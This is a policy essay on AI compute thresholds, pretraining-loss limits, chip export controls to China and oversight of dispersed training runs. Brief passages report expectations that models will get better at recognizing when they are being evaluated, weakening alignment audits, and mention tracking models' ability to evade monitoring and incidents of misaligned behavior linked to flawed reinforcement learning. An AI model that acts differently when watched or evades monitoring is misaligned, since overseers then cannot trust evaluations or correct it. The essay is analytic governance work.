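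Some of the law's duties apply to the company and others to each model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the definition of a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. According to National Law Review, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. Anthropic therefore has this duty if any of its models, released or not, has crossed 10^26 operations. If none has, the duty could still apply once a planned run begins. Nesov guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

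By contrast, a developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not legally require one. The duty to report critical safety incidents also concerns frontier models, so an incident involving a smaller Claude model might not count. New York will have the same gap because it follows California's definition. Anthropic can still publish this information voluntarily.

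A company that has never trained a model above the threshold has none of these duties, however capable its models are. Nesov considers a case in which training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods developed since then need a third as many. Matching it would then take 10^26 operations, exactly California's threshold. Another year of threefold progress would reduce that to 3.3 × 10^25.

California will soon have to consider whether to change its compute threshold. Its Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the statute's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the statute, the definition of "frontier developer" should apply to companies "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The current threshold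 probably meets that standard for Anthropic, but it does not reliably identify frontier models.

### What they mean in the EU

A model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations still used almost ten times the EU's threshold. Nesov's revised guess for an early Claude Opus 4 model, about 7.5 × 10^25, is also well above that threshold. Some smaller Claude models could be below it, since Anthropic says many of its models used considerably less than 10^26.

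The EU's total also includes the generation of synthetic data, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a model with 500 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of training text, that takes

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP

The compute used to generate the synthetic data would alone bring the new model to the threshold. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the same model can have a much larger compute total under EU rules than under California's.

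The Claude figures also give a reason for caution about the proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. That change would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026, unless synthetic data brought them back above the threshold. The European Commission could still have classified them on other grounds, but it would have had to justify each classification separately.

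backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. It is less bad for the strictest of them. A ban above 10^24 operations would still stop a run of 7.5 × 10^25, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that anyone can train a current frontier model with so little. Nesov's answer to backslashN was that the outcome depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need.

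### What is a threshold for?

Researchers were arguing about fixed thresholds well before Anthropic published its figures. In 2024 Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to be a good guide to danger. The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as the best available first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, though they thought compute was an imprecise measure of risk and should not determine which safety measures a developer must take.

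Both sides accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, but they disagree about which mistakes matter. A harmless model caught by the filter means some unnecessary testing and paperwork for the developer, while a dangerous model that the filter misses may not be examined by anyone outside the company. Heim and Koessler's defense works well for harmless models, since closer examination will clear them. It does little about missed dangerous models, and the efficient small models central to Hooker's criticism lead to mistakes of that kind.

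Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, argued in autumn 2024 that regulators cannot fix compute thresholds by adjusting the number. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he wrote that as compute gets cheaper, more small companies cross a fixed threshold, so governments will want to raise it. But developers also learn to use compute more efficiently, so a higher threshold misses more capable models. He gave the example of GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

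The gap in training compute between small models and GPT-4 is narrower than their parameter counts suggest, because small models usually train on more text per parameter and GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token. Still, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, which is below even the proposed treaty's limit.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* offers a good reply to the argument from aging. It suggests that if the first developers to reach a capability act responsibly, others can use the time before it spreads to study it and prepare defenses. A threshold then needs to catch the first model with a new capability, and missing later models that match it matters less. The Claude disclosure weakens this reply, at least for California, because some of the models below the state's 10^26 threshold were at the frontier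 when Anthropic released them. The threshold may therefore have missed some of the first models with new capabilities as well as later ones that matched them.

Regulators also can't tell in advance at what level of training compute a new capability will appear. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Some researchers think such jumps largely result from all-or-nothing scoring. Even if they are right, regulators often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a model can complete a cyberattack.

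Ball accepted that compute thresholds roughly described the models the largest companies would train "over the next couple years". Those two years ended in autumn 2026, around the time his prediction came true.

### Gains that training compute misses

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on text generated by a larger "teacher". For example, the developer might train a 10-billion-parameter student on 2 trillion tokens from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters. The student's training-compute total leaves out most of the relevant compute, which goes into the teacher.

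| Work | Operations | In the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes, in California and the EU |
| Writing the training text | 4 × 10^23 | In the EU; California's definition doesn't mention it |
| Training the teacher | Perhaps 10^26 | Neither definition mentions it |

Even the EU's broader total is only 5.2 × 10^23, about a twentieth of its threshold. The student would normally be weaker than the teacher overall, but it could come close on the tasks its developer chose.

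A legislature could add the compute used to train the teacher to the student's total, but that would be hard to enforce because a developer who buys text from another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into that model. If the rule applied to any AI-written text, it might cover almost every new model, since so much of the web now contains such text. Ansari lists distillation as one of the ways to get around a threshold without any government being able to detect it independently.

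Thresholds based on training compute also miss computation at the time of use. A reasoning model often gives better answers if it can write more before it responds, or if it makes many attempts and keeps the best. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were assuming larger pre-training runs would remain the main route to better models just as companies were turning to computation at the time of use. Ball thought that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have escaped SB 1047, a vetoed California bill with the same 10^26 threshold, even though the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models.

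The computation used to run a model can vary widely. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens. Ten thousand attempts at one hard problem, each 100,000 tokens long, take 2 × 10^20, a million times as many. None of this counts as training, and the developer can't know before release how much computation its customers will use.

Gaining capability through repeated attempts takes extra compute for every problem. Someone with a few chips could make ten thousand attempts at one problem, but not at every problem. Once a developer has distilled a model, however, anyone with a copy can run it with little compute. Distillation is therefore the more serious gap in a rule meant to keep a capability from spreading.

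### Lower thresholds and moving ones

The simplest fix in California would be to lower the threshold to 10^25, which would require a company like Anthropic to report on many more of its models. The burden on small developers, which is the usual objection, would be fairly light. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, developers that reach the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold must publish only a high-level transparency report.

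A lower threshold would also become outdated, so some researchers want one that changes over time. It would have to fall by a factor of g each year to keep covering the same capability, but rise about fivefold a year, along with compute at the frontier, to single out the largest training runs. Hooker favored thresholds that adjust to the models developers are currently releasing. These would keep covering the leading models, but older capabilities would gradually no longer be covered, even if they were still dangerous.

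Later versions of SB 1047 covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, that sum buys more operations, so the threshold effectively rises. This spares small companies, but better algorithms are also making the models below the threshold more capable. The EU's AI Act has no automatic formula for adjusting its compute threshold, as Ansari notes, so each change requires a decision.

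### Testing the models themselves

Regulators could test what models can do instead of using training compute as a proxy. The EU can already use benchmarks to classify a model as high-impact. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. This avoids relying on an outdated compute threshold, but it works only while the companies cooperate.

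Capability tests work better as a complement to a compute filter than as a replacement for it. They come too late to prevent the training of a dangerous model, and somebody still has to decide which of the many thousands of new models to test. They may also become less reliable. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being evaluated or trained, and the main methods of auditing their alignment to get worse. Finding no dangerous ability would then be weaker evidence that a model lacks one than it is today, though finding one would still be strong evidence.

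### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that takes account of better algorithms. The formula is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity, the other common form of the measure, is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

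Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to train past a limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. OpenAI measured perplexity on text from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain explain, so these figures mean little for other kinds of text.

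A limit on loss would not become outdated as training gets more efficient, the way a compute threshold does. If a developer finds a method that reaches the same loss with a sixth of the compute, the limit still applies at the same loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who calls such a limit "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

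Comparing companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. If two models have the same total error of 1,000 on a passage, but one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would remove the difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily create a shared test set.

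Kaplan's objections are more serious. The first is that pretraining loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures he used, with losses from OpenAI and scores from Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the less capable model first. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

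Kaplan also argues that a developer could make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives every token containing one a probability of zero. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to inspect training data and methods to find subtler ones.

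His remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments, so checking them all would be a large task.

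Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep improving their algorithms while they waited at the limit. Someone could steal the unused improvements, or a company could apply them all at once if the limit were lifted. They still support the proposal, because a delay is useful even if companies later make up some of the lost progress, and because developers could add limits on post-training once a basic standard existed. Their argument is reasonable for a voluntary agreement among a few companies that already share some information, but weaker for a law, since a company that wanted to evade a legal limit could manipulate its loss more easily than its count of operations.

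### Rules for whole companies

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Counting the operations for a single model can't capture a company's research speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of a company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute among different uses.

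Rules that apply to whole companies would cover a large developer's small models, its unreleased models and any teacher model it used for distillation. California may move in this direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still treats as open the question of which companies the existing law should cover.

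Outside assessors would need access to a company's most sensitive information, and the public might see little of it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. A regulator with legal powers could demand the evidence and keep it confidential.

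Rules that cover companies based on traits such as revenue work best for companies that are already prominent. A state can identify Anthropic by its revenue, but a small laboratory that trains a comparable model with 9 × 10^25 operations may have almost no revenue. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations would still require that laboratory to come forward.

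## Do export controls still bind when training gets cheaper or more dispersed?

Export controls can keep a rival behind the leaders, but they can't deny it a given capability for long. As training gets cheaper, a country with few chips can build what the leaders could build a year or two earlier, though the leaders can also build something better in the meantime. Most estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers have stayed that close partly by using American chips and the outputs of American models, so tighter controls would probably lengthen the lag.

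### Denial and delay

A government can restrict chip exports to prevent a rival from ever reaching some capability (denial) or to make the rival reach it later (delay). President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described a policy of delay in September 2022, a month before the first controls on AI chips, when he said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

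Better algorithms defeat denial sooner or later, because the compute needed for any fixed capability keeps falling. What they do to delay is less obvious. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyze it with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into the model's performance, p. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Export controls worsen f_h by making each operation more expensive for the rival.

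Progress in either function has two effects. The "access effect" makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach. Training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" lets developers train a better model on the same budget. Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities spread to more developers over time, while those who spend the most on compute stay ahead and discover new capabilities first.

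### Two developers with a tenfold difference in compute

Suppose an American developer trains with 10^26 operations and a Chinese one with 10^25. Both use the same methods, which improve sixfold a year. The table shows how many operations each run would have needed with today's methods.

| Time | American run of 10^26 FLOP | Chinese run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| After 1 year | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
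| After about 15 months | 10^27 | 10^26 |
| After 2 years | 3.6 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

After about 15 months, the Chinese developer can build the model that only the American one can build now, so the attempt to deny it that model has failed. But the American developer's new model is still ahead by the equivalent of ten times the compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, this lead is a constant 0.39 points, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

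The lag in months is shorter if both developers also enlarge their training runs. If R is the ratio of their compute, g the yearly improvement in methods and c the yearly growth in compute, then

lag = ln R ÷ ln(g × c) years

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and each year methods improve sixfold and compute grows fivefold, the follower is 8 months behind. Rapid progress therefore makes the follower look close even when its disadvantage in chips has not changed.

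Controls do more if they stop the follower's compute from growing. Suppose the Chinese developer stays at 10^25 operations while the American developer's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The lag starts at 8 months and rises to 14 after one year and 19 after two. The Chinese developer's models still improve, but only a little more than half as fast as those at the frontier.

### When the lead shrinks or loses its value

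A lead in compute matters less where better performance has little use. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with ten times the compute gains almost nothing there, while others can still catch up. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect. If two models fail at 10 and 20 percent of tasks, and a year of progress halves both rates, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5. But a small edge can be worth a lot in direct competition, and Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and lawsuits as examples.

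A lead also gives limited protection against a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations today could help someone carry out a devastating attack. The Chinese developer in the example could train an equally capable model in 15 months, however far ahead the American developer was by then. The American developer could use those months to find and fix software flaws with its better model. Biological attacks may be harder to defend against, since even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

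Some dangerous tools may never need much compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, which one H100 could do in three days. Chip controls can't stop any government from training a model of that size, or even delay it.

The example also assumes that both developers have the same methods, which secrecy can prevent. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. If the American developer's methods improve sixfold a year and the Chinese developer's only threefold, the tenfold gap becomes equivalent to a twentyfold one after a year and a fortyfold one after two. Catching up with today's American model then takes 25 months instead of 15. Secrecy therefore reinforces export controls while it lasts. If the American developer publishes its model's parameters or someone steals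 them, the Chinese developer gets the capability without training anything.

### What DeepSeek-V3 showed

Many people took DeepSeek's models as proof that the controls had failed. In its technical report, the company put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

DeepSeek calculated its training cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The total covers pre-training, an extra phase to handle longer texts, and post-training. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report states, and it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the servers available to DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had cost about $1.6 billion.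 That estimate is uncertain and includes chips used for other purposes, but it is a better guide to what a competitor would need than the price of one successful run.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on Nvidia H800s. The first American rule, from October 2022, covered only chips that had both high arithmetic speed and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the H100's links while keeping its speed on 16-bit numbers, so it could legally sell the H800 in China until the United States tightened the rule a year later. DeepSeek-V3 therefore shows how much a skilled team could do with good chips that the controls had let through, but it is weak evidence about what the same team could do without them.

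Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that the cost of DeepSeek's V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs, and that its performance was close to that of American models seven to ten months older. He thought this made export controls more important, because future models would need millions of chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Both had commercial reasons for their views, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

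Both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI scored the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 at 136.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released nine months earlier and trained with perhaps eight times the compute, scored 130. But the day after DeepSeek released its update, Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144. Some of that difference came from Gemini's ability to reason before answering. DeepSeek's R1, which also reasons, scored 139.3.

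Compute does not fully explain the scores in the same data. xAI's Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train, almost 90 times as many as R1, but scored slightly lower. R1 had the advantage of reasoning at length, but a developer can still fail to turn a very large lead in chips into a better model.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Estimates for 2026 differ mainly because they are based on different tests.

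Chinese models look strongest in rankings based on users' preferences and familiar tasks. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap with American models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces in tests by Arena (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026).

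Tests of harder or less familiar work show a larger gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyberattack tasks, which matter more to a security agency than web design.

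Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, fell from fourth to twelfth in the world when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October. The new version adds real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. Kimi scores 47 points on it, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and no Chinese model is in the top ten. In the commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) considers the new tests more realistic and suspects that the older ones hid part of the gap between Chinese and American models.

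The gap still looks short when measured in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model with downloadable parameters, 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country have lagged by an average of four months since January. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so this average is a fair guide to how far behind those companies are.

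A lag of several months is about what a large chip disadvantage should produce at present rates of progress. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in total AI compute at about nine to one, which implies a lag of just under 8 months under the formula and rates above. Comparing individual training runs gives a similar result. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took perhaps 16 times as many operations as Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's best model of 2025, which implies a lag of almost 10 months. The match could be partly luck, since the two countries' developers also differ in skill and data, but the short lag does not prove that chips don't matter.

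### Why dispersal is little help to a country short of chips

Decentralized training lets a company combine chips at distant sites, but it adds no chips and wastes some of their work. Suppose a Chinese company has 100,000 H100s split equally among ten data centers. With low-communication methods, training across ten sites takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training at one, so the company could train as good a model as it could with 62,500 H100s in one building. That is about six times the 10,000 chips at each site, and a gain of that size would matter to a company that rents small lots of chips in several countries. It would not be enough to catch up with a competitor that has 900,000 chips.

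Dispersing training has little benefit for developers inside China, because they can build large data centers openly and, if one can't get enough electricity, link several with private fiber.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) reach the same conclusion about export controls in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They argue that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need, and that the largest companies can quickly adopt any method that works better than their own. IsoLoCo, published a year later, supports the second point because it also improves training in a single data center. Kryś, Sharma and Egan add that fast memory accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which keeps those chips expensive for smaller competitors wherever they operate.

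They suggest extending controls to the equipment that links chips inside a server and paying more attention to the speed of chips' memory. This makes sense because each site still needs fast memory and fast internal links to train its copy of the model. The January 2026 rule on sales to China already limits memory bandwidth.

### Chips for experiments and users

A company that could train a leading model with very few chips would still need many more to develop and sell it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research, and that the final training runs of its released models used a minority of the research compute. DeepSeek has also acknowledged using older A100 chips for preparatory work on R1, separate from the training run whose cost it published.

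Reinforcement learning adds to the demand for compute. 祁 expects training AI agents to take a growing amount of it, so a Chinese company that needs fewer chips for pre-training may need the freed chips to train agents.

Companies also need chips to run the AI systems that now do part of their research. According to 祁, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, probably in large part because the company used AI for its research. The estimate is very uncertain, but if it is right, having more chips than competitors also helps a company develop better methods than theirs.

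More chips also allow wider use of a finished model. If China and the United States had equally good models that needed the same hardware, a nine-to-one advantage in chips would let the United States run nine times as many copies. Parrack argues that this would matter across the economy and, if necessary, in the military. Export controls could therefore preserve a US advantage even if the gap in model capability closed.

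Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies shared the country's chips equally and China put all its chips into one project, each American company would have only 1.8 times as many chips as the Chinese project, a smaller lead than the national ratio.

### Distillation

China's progress has sources besides efficient methods and its own chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, from those derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

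Distillation has received the most attention. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training on the outputs of American models on an "industrial" scale. That month, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that analysts had a different, or at least broader, explanation, which credited Chinese companies with using their limited compute efficiently. In November, Reuters cited an unnamed US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

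Anthropic has published figures for some of this activity. 祁 reports that in February it linked about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September it described a larger campaign. The companies have not confirmed these findings in detail, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic blamed unauthorized distillation for the narrowing gap and called for tighter export controls.

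If the 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens each, they would total 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. That is far too little to replace pre-training but plenty for post-training, since DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples. Distillation therefore probably helps most with reasoning and agent skills, and a company that uses it still needs enough chips to pre-train a strong model.

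Better evidence comes from American companies' efforts to make distillation harder. Z.AI, a Beijing company, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The model has about 3 trillion parameters, so other things could also have delayed it. In the meantime, Z.AI found another way to make progress. It released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and a new design that the company says lets it match models three or four times as large.

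Distillation also makes the follower's progress depend on the leader's, so tilmanr and Schaeffer think the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A rival that relied mainly on their outputs would slow down too, while one with its own methods and chips could catch up and pass them. We can't tell from the current lag which kind of rival China would be.

### Rented, smuggled and stockpiled chips

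Chinese companies have also kept using American chips, and renting them abroad may have been the easiest way to do so. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Even a tenth of that capacity could power about 200,000 H100s, which would supply as much computing power for training as Huawei's planned 2026 output.

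Smuggling may have been on a similar scale. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody keeps a reliable count. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organization RAND, compared finding diverted chips to finding a needle in a haystack, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not know where all the chips and data centers were.

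Stockpiles explain a good deal about DeepSeek's early models but less about those of 2026. Its parent company bought about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 controls, and the H800s came before the 2023 controls. A stockpile stays useful for training because better methods get more out of the same chips. But like the Chinese developer in the example whose compute doesn't grow, its owner falls further behind each year unless it finds new chips.

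Companies would not go to such trouble for American chips if they could do as well without them. This is evidence that the controls target something Chinese developers need, and that enforcement has been poor. The controls also have drawbacks, because they give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and to develop more efficient methods. American companies can then copy those methods. 祁 thinks they have, and notes that some OpenAI and Google models now compete with Chinese ones on cost.

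The remote-access rule that BIS introduced in November 2026 will be a stronger test of export controls than DeepSeek-V3 was. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Some data centers in Asia are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Data centers that already served Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, so any large effect on new models would probably not appear until later that year.

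## Could regulators find and stop a dispersed training run?

The November 2026 rule counts linked data centers together, but someone first has to discover that they are linked. Regulators can easily find a large company that trains across its own sites, because it buys tens of thousands of chips and builds in the open. Volunteer projects advertise publicly, though it may be unclear who is responsible for them. An organization that trains in secret on a modest number of chips in several places is hard to find, and most of the tools that would help are still proposals.

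### What dispersal makes harder

Kryś and colleagues warn that dispersed training makes "compute structuring" easier. In banking, structuring means splitting a large deposit into small ones that stay below the amount a bank must report. A developer can similarly divide one training run among several cloud providers, so that each sees only an ordinary customer. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication methods make this much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

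Dispersal could also make a run harder to stop. A government can halt training in a single data center by ordering the operator to shut it down. In a peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate directly, and the rest carry on if some drop out. Shutting down the machines in one country might only slow the run. Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no project was fully decentralized, though some aimed to be. Pluralis-8B wasn't either, because Pluralis alone ran the model's first and last stages and could have ended the run by switching off its own machines.

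They still worry that capabilities will spread as more groups become able to train advanced models. Stopping a training run doesn't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. However, Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model for many users still takes large clusters, so governments would keep some control over how widely people could use it.

### Who is responsible for a volunteer run?

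A company that links its own data centers is responsible for the whole run, and one order to the company can stop training at every site. If some sites are abroad, the government may need help from other countries, but it knows which ones to ask.

Volunteer networks are also easy to see, because they need publicity to attract chips and money. But the work on Covenant-72B was split among its organizer, dozens of participants and the Bittensor network, which the organizer has since left.

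If a similar run passed 10^26 operations, California's law would apply to anyone who had trained the model or started to train it. That would probably include the company organizing the run, but it is less clear whether it would include someone who lent eight chips for a week. Without an organizing company, there would be no obvious person or group to publish a safety framework or obey an emergency shutdown order. Covenant-72B used only about half a percent of the law's compute threshold, so legislators still have time to decide who would be responsible for such a run, for example whoever launches it.

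Because a secret training run can't advertise for volunteers, it is more likely to come from a single company or government that controls all the machines, even if other companies own them on paper.

### Which tools exist?

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers evasion serious enough to recommend whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters. The table compares the main options.

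| Response | What it needs | Most useful against | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | A record of where each chip belongs and a way to check | Smuggled chips | Bill before Congress |
| Cluster registration | A size limit that counts linked sites together | Companies that report honestly | US reporting rule revoked in 2025 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Ownership checks, with results shared between providers | Runs on rented chips | US rule in force for large Chinese customers |
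| Whistleblower rewards | Insiders who are willing to talk | Secret company runs | Proposed in a 2025 Senate bill |
| Financial tracing | Access to bank and company records | Large purchases through shell companies | Available to investigators in individual cases |
| Inspections | Inspectors with permission to enter | Sites already under suspicion | In limited use for exported chips |

### Tracking chips

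The Center for a New American Security's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that neither exporters nor US officials could reliably tell who held AI chips after export. Location checks would address part of this problem. A server in a known place sends the chip a short message and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply comes through optical fiber in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. With servers in the right places, officials could confirm that a chip is not in China without learning its exact location or what it is computing.

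CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends combining pings with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It finds pings more robust than inventory tools or video inspections, and cheaper than physical inspections. CSET also wants a single body to track where each chip should be, even after several resales, which would amount to a registry. It expects the system to produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

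The main shortcoming of a location check for dispersed training is that it doesn't show what a chip is computing or which other chips it is working with. A run split among data centers in permitted countries would pass every check. Tracking would help mainly by making it harder to gather chips that no government knows about.

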